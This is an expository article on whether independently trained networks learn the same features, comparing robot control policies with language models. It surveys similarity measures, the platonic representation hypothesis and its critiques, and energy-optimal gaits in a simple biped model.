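# Physical constraints and the universality of learned features: robot control policies compared with language models

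## What does it mean for two networks to learn the same features?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how trained neural networks work internally. Researchers examine a network's weights and its activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes using those weights and passes to the next layer. Many of them study language models, and many rely on universality, the claim that independently trained networks learn the same features or mechanisms. A researcher who finds a feature in one language model and looks for it in another is relying on a universality prior, the assumption that comparable models will probably contain it too.

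Networks now also control robots, and it is unclear whether the prior should carry over to them. Gravity, friction and the shape of a body rule out most ways of moving, which might push separately trained controllers toward the same solution. But training often rewards only the outcome, and a robot can usually reach the same outcome by many different movements.

### Control policies and how they learn

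A control policy is a network that maps observations, and sometimes an instruction, to a robot's actions. For a four-legged robot, the observations might be joint angles, joint speeds and the tilt of the trunk, and the actions might be target positions for twelve motors. The policy runs many times a second in what engineers call a closed loop, where each action moves the body and so changes the policy's next observations.

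The world moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action and $T$ represents the physics. The policy chooses $a_t$, so it affects every later state. A policy's state-visitation distribution describes how often the robot reaches each state while running that policy. Two policies that differ slightly at one moment can receive quite different inputs a second later.

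Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, they collect demonstrations, often by having a person steer the robot remotely, and adjust the network's weights until it reproduces the demonstrated action for each recorded observation. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrated actions. The policy tries different actions, usually in a simulator, a reward function scores the results (say, distance walked minus energy used), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more probable. Such a reward does not specify a gait. The policy also generates its own training data, because its actions affect what it observes.

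Language models, by contrast, are first trained to predict the next word. The model receives a passage of text and outputs a probability for every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that actually follows. The model's predictions don't change the corpus, so two models trained on the same corpus get the same inputs and targets. Imitation learning is similar during training, but once the robot runs, the policy's own errors take it into states outside the recorded data. The contrast with robot control is sharpest in the first stage of language-model training, because many language models later get some reinforcement learning, and any model that generates text takes its own words as input.

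### The universality claim

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated the claim in the form interpretability researchers now discuss, though they noted that others had already suggested "convergent learning". They studied image-recognition networks and defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons (often just one neuron). A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Universality, the third of their three "speculative" claims, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that two kinds of low-level detector, one for curves and one for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, appeared in four different architectures. They thought interpretability could survive without universality but would become a different science. If the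 claim holds, researchers can compile something like a periodic table of features and use it across models. If it mostly fails, they have to pick a few models that matter to society and start again whenever those models change.

### Four levels of agreement

Two networks can agree in their behaviour, the geometry of their representations, their individual features, or their circuits. They agree in behaviour if they map the same inputs to the same outputs. Equal reward does not establish this for robot policies, because two walking robots with the same reward may move quite differently. Networks agree in geometry if their layers place the same situations close together and the same situations far apart. They agree in features if single neurons or directions in each respond to the same things, and in circuits if they also compute those features from the same inputs or earlier features, using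 the same arrangement of weights.

Agreement in behaviour does not force agreement in geometry. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, put the relation this way: if outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer (unless the final layer alone explains the gap), but similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations. A bit of algebra from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, shows how easily this happens. Let $X$ be a layer's activations and $W$ the weights that follow. Multiply the activations by any invertible matrix $A$ and the weights by its inverse, and the next layer receives exactly what it received before:

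$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW$$

If $A$ scales one neuron by a factor of 100, the distances between the inputs' representations change drastically, but the output stays the same. Matching outputs on a test set are even weaker evidence, because the test inputs may be easy, as Klabunde and colleagues warn. Networks tend to differ more on unusual inputs.

Nor do shared features imply shared circuits. Take a two-legged robot and a feature that is active when exactly one foot is on the ground. Let $a$ be 1 when the left foot is down and 0 when it is up, and let $b$ do the same for the right foot. ReLU is the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. One network could compute the feature as

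$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),$$

with one neuron for "left only" and one for "right only". Another could compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),$$

which counts the feet on the ground and subtracts two when both are down. On all four combinations of feet the results are identical. Now put half the normal load on each foot, so that $a = b = 0.5$. The "left only, right only" circuit gives 0, and the counting circuit gives 1. An interpretability result about how the feature works in one of these networks would be false of the other, and nobody would notice until the robot stood in an odd way.

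The difference between geometry and features causes the most confusion in practice, because people cite popular similarity scores to support claims about features when those scores measure geometry.

### The measures

In most comparisons, researchers feed the same $n$ inputs to both networks and record the activations of a chosen layer in each. This gives a matrix $X$ for one network and $Y$ for the other, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. (Choosing the inputs is a separate problem for policies in a closed loop.) Every measure of similarity then ignores some differences between $X$ and $Y$. The mildest is a reordering of the neurons, which nearly all measures ignore. Many also ignore overall scale and rotation, which mixes neurons but preserves all distances. Some ignore any invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions and squash others. A high score is weaker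 evidence that two networks learned the same features when the measure ignores more of these differences.

**Centered kernel alignment (CKA).** For each network, compute how similar every pair of inputs is, using the dot product of their activations. This gives two $n \times n$ tables, $XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $YY^{\mathsf T}$. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it, once each column of activations has been shifted to mean zero. In its linear form the formula is

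$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotation and overall scale, but uneven stretching lowers it. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for measures of this kind: in two networks of identical design trained from different starting weights, a layer's best match should be the corresponding layer in the other network. Across ten image classifiers linear CKA passed 99.3% of the time. Linear regression managed 45.4%, and the best variant of an older family of measures, canonical correlation analysis, 15.1%.

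CKA weights each direction by its variance, so a high score shows that the two layers agree in the directions along which activations vary most. The networks that Kornblith and colleagues tested shared only about ten dimensions in their last hidden layer, which is also the number of classes they had to tell apart. A feature that varies little or fires rarely, such as one that might matter to a robot during a fall, can be present in one network and missing from the other with hardly any effect on the score.

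**Mutual nearest-neighbour score (mutual k-NN).** For each input $i$, list its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other inputs according to each network, and take the share of the list on which both agree:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

Here $S_X(i)$ and $S_Y(i)$ are the two lists of neighbours. The score ignores rotation, overall scale, the order of neighbours within a list, and distances between far-apart inputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) preferred it to CKA because it ignores those long distances. CKA had shown them only a very weak trend, and they doubted that two models need to agree on exactly how different unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. A high score therefore shows that two networks agree on which inputs are close to each other, but they may still disagree on how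 those neighbourhoods are arranged relative to one another.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models by measuring the overlap between their lists of ten nearest neighbours, drawn from 1,024 captioned images. The score rose with the models' ability but reached only 0.16 out of 1, while random lists would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement plus noise, or weak agreement.

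**Linear regression between activations.** Predict each neuron of $X$ as a weighted sum of the neurons of $Y$, and report the share of variance that the prediction explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

The score is asymmetric. It is unchanged by any invertible linear map of $Y$, the network used to make the prediction, but for $X$ it is unchanged only by rotation and scaling. A high score shows that whatever $X$ contains can also be read linearly from $Y$. $Y$ may contain much more, and it may not use the part that matches. If $Y$ has as many linearly independent neurons as there are inputs, the fit is perfect for any $X$, even random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues proved a general version of this for every measure that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps. The usual safeguard is to test the fit on held-out inputs.

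In model stitching, researchers take the early layers of network $f$ and the late layers of network $g$, freeze both, and train a small map $h$ between them. The combined network computes $g_{\text{late}}(h(f_{\text{early}}(x)))$, and researchers compare its error with that of $g$ alone. The test cannot detect differences between the two networks' representations that $h$ can undo. If $h$ is linear, these include any linear map, which is why Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) kept $h$ very simple in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They found that image classifiers trained from different random starting weights can be stitched together at every layer with little increase in error.

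Stitching tests more directly than the geometric scores whether $g$ can use what $f$ has computed, but a good result does not show that the two networks represent the same information. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers from very different depths of small networks and often got high accuracy. They suspected that $h$ was finding some other input that happened to make the late layers work. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched even clustered random noise into image classifiers. This can work when the noise has one cluster per class, because $h$ can map each cluster to a region that $g$ already labels correctly.

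The stitching result depends heavily on how researchers train $h$. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training it on the final outputs is too lenient, and that training it to copy $g$'s activations at the seam can be too strict, since it penalises differences that the later layers never use. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on stitching error from the agreement between the two networks' similarity tables, so networks with similar geometry stitch well. The noise result shows that networks can also stitch well without similar geometry.

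To compare two networks by **sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature matching**, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations. Each autoencoder is a smaller network that rewrites every activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then run both networks on the same inputs, correlate every feature in one dictionary with every feature in the other, and pair the best matches. The matching depends only on each feature's pattern of firing across inputs, so it ignores which neurons carry the feature, which direction it points in and how strongly it is scaled.

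Two features with a high correlation fire on the same inputs, but they may detect different things. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies, which would correlate strongly on ordinary photographs. A high correlation also does not show how each network computes or uses the feature. A low correlation is ambiguous too, because the dictionaries used to extract the features are themselves produced by a random training process, so the mismatch may come from the dictionaries rather than the networks.

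### A worked example

Suppose two balancing robots have the same body, and each policy has a layer with two neurons that together encode how the robot leans. In network A, neuron 1 tracks forward lean and neuron 2 tracks rightward lean. Network B uses the same code turned by 45 degrees, so its neurons track the two diagonals. Four test inputs give these activations:

| Robot leans | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
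|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| back | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| left | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Every column has mean zero. Both $X^{\mathsf T}X$ and $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$ equal twice the identity matrix, so each has norm $\sqrt{8}$ and the denominator of CKA is 8. The matrix $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ is twice a rotation matrix, and its squared norm is also 8, so CKA is 1. Mutual k-NN with $k=2$ is also 1, regression explains all the variance, and a linear stitching map only has to undo the rotation. If the next layer is linear, B can send the same commands to its motors as A.

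Yet no neuron in A has a counterpart in B. Each of A's two neurons has a correlation of either 0.71 or −0.71 with each of B's two. Switching off the neuron in B in the same position as A's "forward lean" neuron would therefore also disrupt B's representation of sideways lean.

If features are neurons, the two networks don't share one here. If features are directions, as Olah and colleagues define them, both networks have a "forward lean" feature, but its direction is different in B. A sparse autoencoder could find it, because in these four inputs the robot leans only one way at a time, and one dictionary entry per kind of lean gives the sparsest description. If the robot had leaned in all directions equally often, no direction would stand out, and two autoencoders might well learn different ones.

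The rotation is harmless only while what follows is linear. Put a ReLU after the layer, and A turns both "back" and "left" into (0, 0), whereas B turns "back" into (0, 0.71) and "left" into (0, 0). No linear map connects the two codes any longer. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, built a theorem on this effect. They call agreement up to a linear map and a shift "weak" alignment, and a one-to-one match between neurons, up to scaling, "strong" alignment. If two networks align weakly at two successive layers, then every neuron at the earlier layer whose nonlinearity the task really uses must have a partner in the other network. The share of matched neurons is at least

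$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the width of the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of such neurons with which any network of that design can solve the task. A task that needs 64 of them in a layer of 256 guarantees partners for a quarter of the layer.

So geometry can force two networks to agree on features, but only if the task is hard and the networks have little spare capacity. For an easy task in a wide layer, the bound is close to zero. Real networks seem to have plenty of spare capacity. Kornblith and colleagues report that an earlier study looked for sets of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other and found only very small ones in the intermediate layers, even though CKA can match such layers almost without error.

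### Which networks to compare

Universality also depends on how different the two networks were to begin with. In the mildest comparison, they share a task, a robot body and an architecture, and differ only in the random seed, which sets random choices in training such as the initial weights and the order of the data. If they still learn different features, the task allows more than one solution, and those random choices determine which one each network learns.

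Comparing networks with different architectures is a harder test than comparing seeds, and there is already some reason to treat the two separately. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks trained on the same small tasks and found that their CKA scores clustered by architecture. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, saw something similar in world models, which predict the next state of a simulated control task from the current state and action but, unlike policies, do not choose actions. Measured by mutual k-NN scores, the networks with transformer image encoders mostly grew more alike during training, while the one with an older convolutional encoder stayed different. Li and colleagues also ran stitching tests, because similar geometry does not establish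 that one model can plan with another's representations.

Policies are even harder to compare when the robots have different bodies, and the measures of similarity start to fail. A six-legged robot and a four-legged one have different sensors and motors, so their policies share neither inputs nor a list of actions. Someone first has to decide which situations correspond, such as "mid-stride" for each robot. Huh and colleagues faced the same difficulty with images and text, and handled it by using captioned pictures. Their platonic representation hypothesis, the boldest claim of universality at the level of geometry, is that capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training objective or kind of data. They had not yet seen the same convergence in robotics, which they attributed partly to slow, expensive hardware that limits how much varied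 training data anyone can collect.

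## How strong is the evidence for universality in language models?

Researchers have tested for universality far more often in language models than in robot policies, so the language model results are the standard for judging policies. Most of the quantitative results measure the geometry of representations, and evidence about individual features is more limited.

### Neurons and dictionary entries

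The best-known result from before 2025 comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024), which compared neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. These models were small and dated even in 2024. Gurnee and colleagues ran them on 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others. Because any neuron will correlate somewhat with some other neuron by chance, they also measured how well each neuron matched a randomly rotated copy of the other model's layer, and called it universal only if its real match was much better. Between 1% and 5% of neurons passed. Most of these had a clear meaning, and a few kinds had a recognisable function in small circuits, such as making the model more or less certain about the next word.

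So at least 95% of the neurons had no close match in a model that differed only in its random seed. Features may be more universal than neurons, because two networks can spread the same feature over different neurons, as the two balancing robots did. Sparse autoencoders should recover such a feature from both networks.

Autoencoders trained on the same language model can also learn different features from each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features appeared in both autoencoders. The overlap depended on the type of autoencoder, and a currently popular type was among the less stable. Two different language models could therefore have nearly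 everything in common and still show an overlap of only 30%.

More recently, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared models without matching entries one by one. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of many text and image models and found that the sparse codes usually agreed better between models than the original activations did. This is expected if the models share a set of attributes ("is an animal", "is outdoors") but arrange and weight them differently. However, the similarity measures compare tables of similarities between inputs, so the result is still about geometry. It shows that the attributes as a whole sort inputs alike, but leaves open how many individual entries have a counterpart in another model.

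Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models (which turn a whole text into one vector) agree more on common words than on rare ones. The disagreement is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of a word's frequency, as an estimation error would be if each occurrence were a sample. The prior for universality should therefore be weaker for rare concepts, and many features that safety researchers care about are probably rare.

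### The platonic hypothesis and its test

Most of the argument since 2024 has been about the platonic representation hypothesis. In the wording of Huh and colleagues, networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces." They give one candidate for what that model could be. Imagine a world of discrete events, and a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Under mild conditions, the best such network satisfies

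$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

where $f(a)$ is the network's vector for observation $a$, $P(a\mid b)$ is the probability of meeting $a$ near $b$, $P(a)$ is its probability overall, and $c$ is a constant. Two observations get similar vectors if one makes the other more likely, as thunder does with lightning. If photographs and sentences both recorded every event without loss, these probabilities would be the same for both, and a network trained on photographs would end up with exactly the same table of similarities as one trained on sentences.

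Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. They tested whether the agreement between language and image models at least grows. They used language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and vision transformers trained to classify images, to fill in missing patches, to learn from images without labels (DINOv2), or to match images with captions (CLIP). The language models read captions from Wikipedia, and the vision models saw the matching pictures. For each pair of models, they computed the mutual k-NN score for every combination of layers and kept the highest.

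The score rose roughly linearly with the language model's skill at predicting text, and better vision models also aligned better. CLIP, which had learned from captions, scored highest, but it lost some of its advantage after further training on image classification. More detailed captions also raised the score. Huh and colleagues propose several causes for convergence, including broader tasks and larger models. But the top score was only 0.16, so even the best pairs disagreed on most of their neighbours. The case for the hypothesis has always depended on the upward trend rather than on high scores, and much of the later work disputes that trend.

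### How much agreement comes from luck?

Even unrelated networks score above zero on most similarity measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this chance score rises with network size, which is a serious problem for the hypothesis that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow.

One reason is width. If a layer has many neurons and the test has few inputs, random patterns line up by accident. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA over all random re-pairings of the inputs:

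$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{p_X\,p_Y}}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, and $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the effective numbers of dimensions over which each layer's activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of pure noise with 4,096 neurons each have an effective dimension of about 819, so their expected CKA is 0.80. Activations in real layers spread over far fewer dimensions, so the baseline is lower, but it still varies across layers and models. The baseline for mutual k-NN is $k/(n-1)$, regardless of layer width.

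Depth adds to the problem because Huh and colleagues kept the best score over all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs and two with 48 layers have 2,304, so the best score for the deeper models tends to be higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair the images with the wrong captions, recompute the whole statistic, including the search for the best layers, and repeat this many times. Let $\tau$ be the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

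$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

so a perfect match still scores 1 and anything that luck would readily produce scores 0. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models in the setting Huh and colleagues had used. Before calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45. Another measure that uses all distances, Procrustes distance, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Mutual k-NN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that looks only at short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seemed to agree on who is near whom without agreeing on how near. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

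Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for this pattern. They assume that each input has a short list of attributes that is the same for every model, and that each model has its own vector for each attribute and its own weights. If noise and overlap between the attribute vectors are small, inputs that share many attributes end up close together in every model, but the exact distances differ because they depend on each model's weights. This explanation follows from the assumptions of their statistical model, and other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

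### Shi and colleagues' reply

Shi and colleagues think that several of these disputes arise because people apply different tests and treat the results as competing answers to the same question. They call each test a criterion, which consists of a relation that two models must share, a tolerance, and a protocol that fixes the layers, the preprocessing and any calibration. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on their order, which in turn implies agreement on every input's nearest neighbours. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, if one network compresses long distances more than short ones, every neighbour list stays the same while CKA can drop.

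Mathematicians call an ordering of this kind a lattice when any two members have a nearest common upper and lower bound, which is where the "lattice representation hypothesis" gets its name. The platonic hypothesis, read strictly, is at the top of the ordering because its idealised learners agree on all distances, while the neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues offered as evidence is near the bottom. Even a perfect neighbour score would therefore leave most of the claim untested, though I would not call this a refutation.

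They also use the framework to object to the Aristotelian result. Gröger and colleagues calibrate a maximum over layers, and the threshold $\tau$ for a maximum tends to follow the layer pair with the highest baseline, which may not be the pair that matches best. Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.55 and 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the larger model looks less aligned even though its best match is better. Its higher threshold may come from one very high-dimensional layer elsewhere in the network.

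To see whether this happens in practice, Shi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold, but vanished, shrank or reversed in the other three families. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three model sizes each, too few to make any trend statistically convincing. One of their predictions also failed, because calibrating each pair of layers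 before taking the maximum still reversed the trend on LLaMA-1.

They also tested the effect of clipping extreme activations, which Huh and colleagues do before comparing models. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trends with model size at middle depth went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual k-NN. Neighbour overlap therefore remains after calibration, but in at least one model family its growth with size depends on a preprocessing step that readers could easily overlook.

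### Coarse agreement and fine agreement

In a set of only 1,024 images, an image's tenth-nearest neighbour may have little to do with it, so two models can agree because no better match is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 queries but searched pools of up to 15 million image–caption pairs. In a pool that size, a vision model can match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption to one about the same make. The models then disagree even though both matches are sensible.

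As the pool grew, the overlap between DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest. Pairs of models that handle the same kind of data, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools. The image–text score held steady when the number of neighbours was set at 1% of the pool's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

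Shi and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024, so the test with the larger pool partly measures something different. They are right, and Koepke and colleagues say much the same about their own test. But enlarging the pool does not lower all scores equally. In a similar experiment by Shi and colleagues, the median vision–language overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the pool grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned images. The overlap between Pythia-410M language models that differed only in their seed hardly changed, with the fitted slope implying a loss of about 4% over the same range. The loss for pairs of vision models was in between. So the fine-grained disagreement between images and text and the fine-grained agreement between language models both look real.

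Koepke and colleagues then tested the same contrast with 50,000 labelled photographs and long machine-written captions. For each model, they listed the distances between all pairs of inputs, then computed the rank correlation between the lists.

Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, six language models from different families agreed on this ordering at 0.94 to 0.98. Vision and language models agreed less with each other at every level of detail, and longer captions stopped improving their agreement somewhere between 100 and 250 words. This suggests that information missing from the captions doesn't explain the gap alone, since longer captions should then have kept narrowing it.

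This experiment also shows that the choice of similarity measure matters a lot. Measured by CKA, the similarity between vision and language models was 83–92% of that between two vision models, but measured by rank correlation over all distances, it was only 51–58%. Three directions of variation accounted for 80% of the CKA weight, so the high CKA mostly reflects a few broad distinctions.

The link between alignment and capability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. On benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued on the kinds of test that Huh and colleagues had used, which are closer to plain text prediction. Language models have improved greatly since 2024,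 so if alignment rises with capability, the trend should have been easy to see in the newer models.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling can show whether two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways, but not whether training caused them to. The natural way to test that is to compare them with untrained networks.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, made this comparison with language models from eight families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models, which have random weights, and 0.612 between trained models. Neighbour overlap, the measure that survives shuffling best, also failed this test. It was 0.592 between untrained models and 0.435 between trained models, while chance would give less than 0.01.

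To explain why random networks agree so well, Usama and Chang point to the shared design of transformers, the architecture that nearly all language models use. Another reason is probably that a random network keeps some of the similarity already present in its input, so two prompts with many words in common produce similar activations even before training.

So a raw CKA of 0.6, or even 0.85, is not evidence by itself that two networks learned the same thing. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would also be a mistake, because the scores may reflect shared words between prompts in untrained networks and shared meaning in trained ones, and a single number cannot separate the two. The size of the gap is doubtful too. When Usama and Chang sort the problems by difficulty, they report averages of 0.830 to 0.897 for trained models, and they do not reconcile these with 0.612. It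 is safest to conclude only that untrained models can score about as high as trained ones.

The researchers split each model at the layer where a simple classifier, reading the activations, can first predict better than chance whether the answer will be correct. CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Random networks reach 0.864, so the high similarity before the split may owe little to learning, though the researchers take it as a sign that models encode their input alike. The drop to 0.274 is more informative, because it suggests that trained models diverge as they turn a problem into an answer.

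Usama and Chang also trained the classifier on one model and applied it to another, where it was right 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%. Removing the relevant directions from the activations changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on which problems they included. They conclude that models share information about correctness without using it, but the classifier's lead of about three percentage points over guessing suggests that the models share little of this information.

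Mathematics was an exception in Usama and Chang's data, with models agreeing more on problems that most of them solved (0.89) than on problems that most of them failed (0.76). The reverse was true for science and truthfulness problems, and there was hardly a difference for common sense. They suggest, post hoc, that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. People who expect physics to make robot policies similar make the same kind of argument.

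### The prior that this evidence supports

Two language models that share a design and differ only in their seed can reasonably be expected to agree closely in geometry, down to fine distinctions between inputs. Expectations should be slightly lower but still high for models from different families, at least when they read ordinary descriptive text. For a language model and a vision model, it is reasonable to expect agreement on broad categories but not on finer structure. How much of this agreement comes from training will remain uncertain until someone runs the same test on untrained networks.

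The prior for individual features should be weaker. If a researcher finds a direction in one language model that responds to a common concept, something in a second model trained on similar text will probably respond to the same inputs, because the two models have such similar geometry. This is an inference, and nobody has a trustworthy figure for the share of features that two models have in common. The researcher should not expect a matching neuron, since only 1–5% of neurons matched in GPT-2, or a matching entry in a separately trained dictionary. A counterpart is less likely for rare concepts and in the later layers, where models settle on an answer.

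There is very little evidence for universality at the level of circuits, beyond the few neuron roles that recur across GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. An explanation of how one model computes something therefore needs to be tested again in the next model.

All of this evidence comes from models with public weights, because outsiders cannot record the activations of closed models. For control policies, the fairest comparison is between networks that differ only in their random seed, which is also the mildest test of universality. Language models set a high standard on this test, since their geometry agrees across seeds even at fine scales.

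## How far do physics and the body determine good behaviour?

People could move on two legs in many ways, but they nearly always walk or run. If simple mechanics explains this, separately trained controllers might also settle on the same few gaits, because the alternatives waste energy or end in a fall. This is the strongest argument for convergence in robot control, but it applies only to behaviour.

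### Walking and running as energy minima

Srinivasan and Ruina (2006), in *Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running*, tested the energy explanation on a very simple two-legged model. The body is a single point with mass. The legs weigh nothing, and each is a telescoping strut that can push on the ground with any pattern of force during a step. At most one foot touches the ground at a time, and every step repeats the last. A computer searched for the pattern of force that uses the least muscle work per unit of weight and distance:

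$$C = \frac{1}{mgd}\int_0^{t_{\text{step}}} \big[F(t)\,\dot l(t)\big]^+\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the force along the leg, $\dot l$ is the rate at which the leg lengthens, $m$ is the body's mass, $g$ is gravity and $d$ is the length of a step. The bracket includes only positive work, so absorbing energy adds nothing to the total.

Without further limits, the solutions that use the least energy are unrealistic. Either the legs grow until the walker rolls like a giant wheel or, because swinging a leg takes no energy in this model, the steps shrink towards zero. Srinivasan and Ruina therefore capped the leg length at $L$ and ran the search separately for each combination of speed and step length. Once they measured everything in units of leg length and gravity, only the speed $V = v/\sqrt{gL}$ and the step length $D = d/L$ were left to vary.

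Every computer search approached one of three gaits. At low speed the body vaults over a straight leg like an upside-down pendulum, roughly as in walking. At high speed it bounces from one free flight to the next, as in running. In between is a hybrid called pendular running. For each speed and step length, searches from several different seeds all approached the same solution. This is the result expected from the physical argument, although the computer optimised a pattern of force directly and no network had to learn anything.

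The reason for so few gaits is that a leg does work only when it pushes and lengthens at the same time. A pendulum arc keeps the length fixed and a flight keeps the force at zero, so both are free. The best gaits join these free stretches with brief impulses, and the cheapest is the one with the smallest impulses. The cost of running comes to $D/8V^2$. The cost of walking is $DV_I^2/(8-2D^2)$, where $V_I$ is the body's speed just before the foot pushes off. For steps half a leg long, the two formulas give:

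| Speed $V$ | Cost of walking | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.250 |
| 0.95 | 0.064 | 0.069 |

At the lower speed, running uses about twelve times as much energy as walking, so any controller penalized for energy use should walk. At the higher speed, the difference is only about 8%, so a controller that chose the less efficient gait would waste very little energy.

People switch from walking to running at about $V = 0.65$, close to the speed at which walking stops being optimal in the model. The model matches people less well on its third gait, which they seem to use little. Srinivasan and Ruina list several features they left out, including tendons, extended feet and the energy used to swing a leg, and say they don't know which of these contribute most to the mismatch.

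### Size, gravity and the Froude number

The square of $V$ is the Froude number,

$$\mathrm{Fr} = \frac{v^2}{gL}$$

which the ship designer William Froude introduced to compare hulls of different sizes. The zoologist R. McNeill Alexander applied it to legs. As *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* explains his principle of dynamic similarity, bodies that are scaled copies of each other should use the same gait at the same Froude number. The number also sets a limit on walking. A body of mass $m$ that pivots over a leg of length $L$ needs a force of $mv^2/L$ to stay on its arc, and gravity can supply at most $mg$. The Froude number is the ratio of the two. Above 1, the body leaves the ground.

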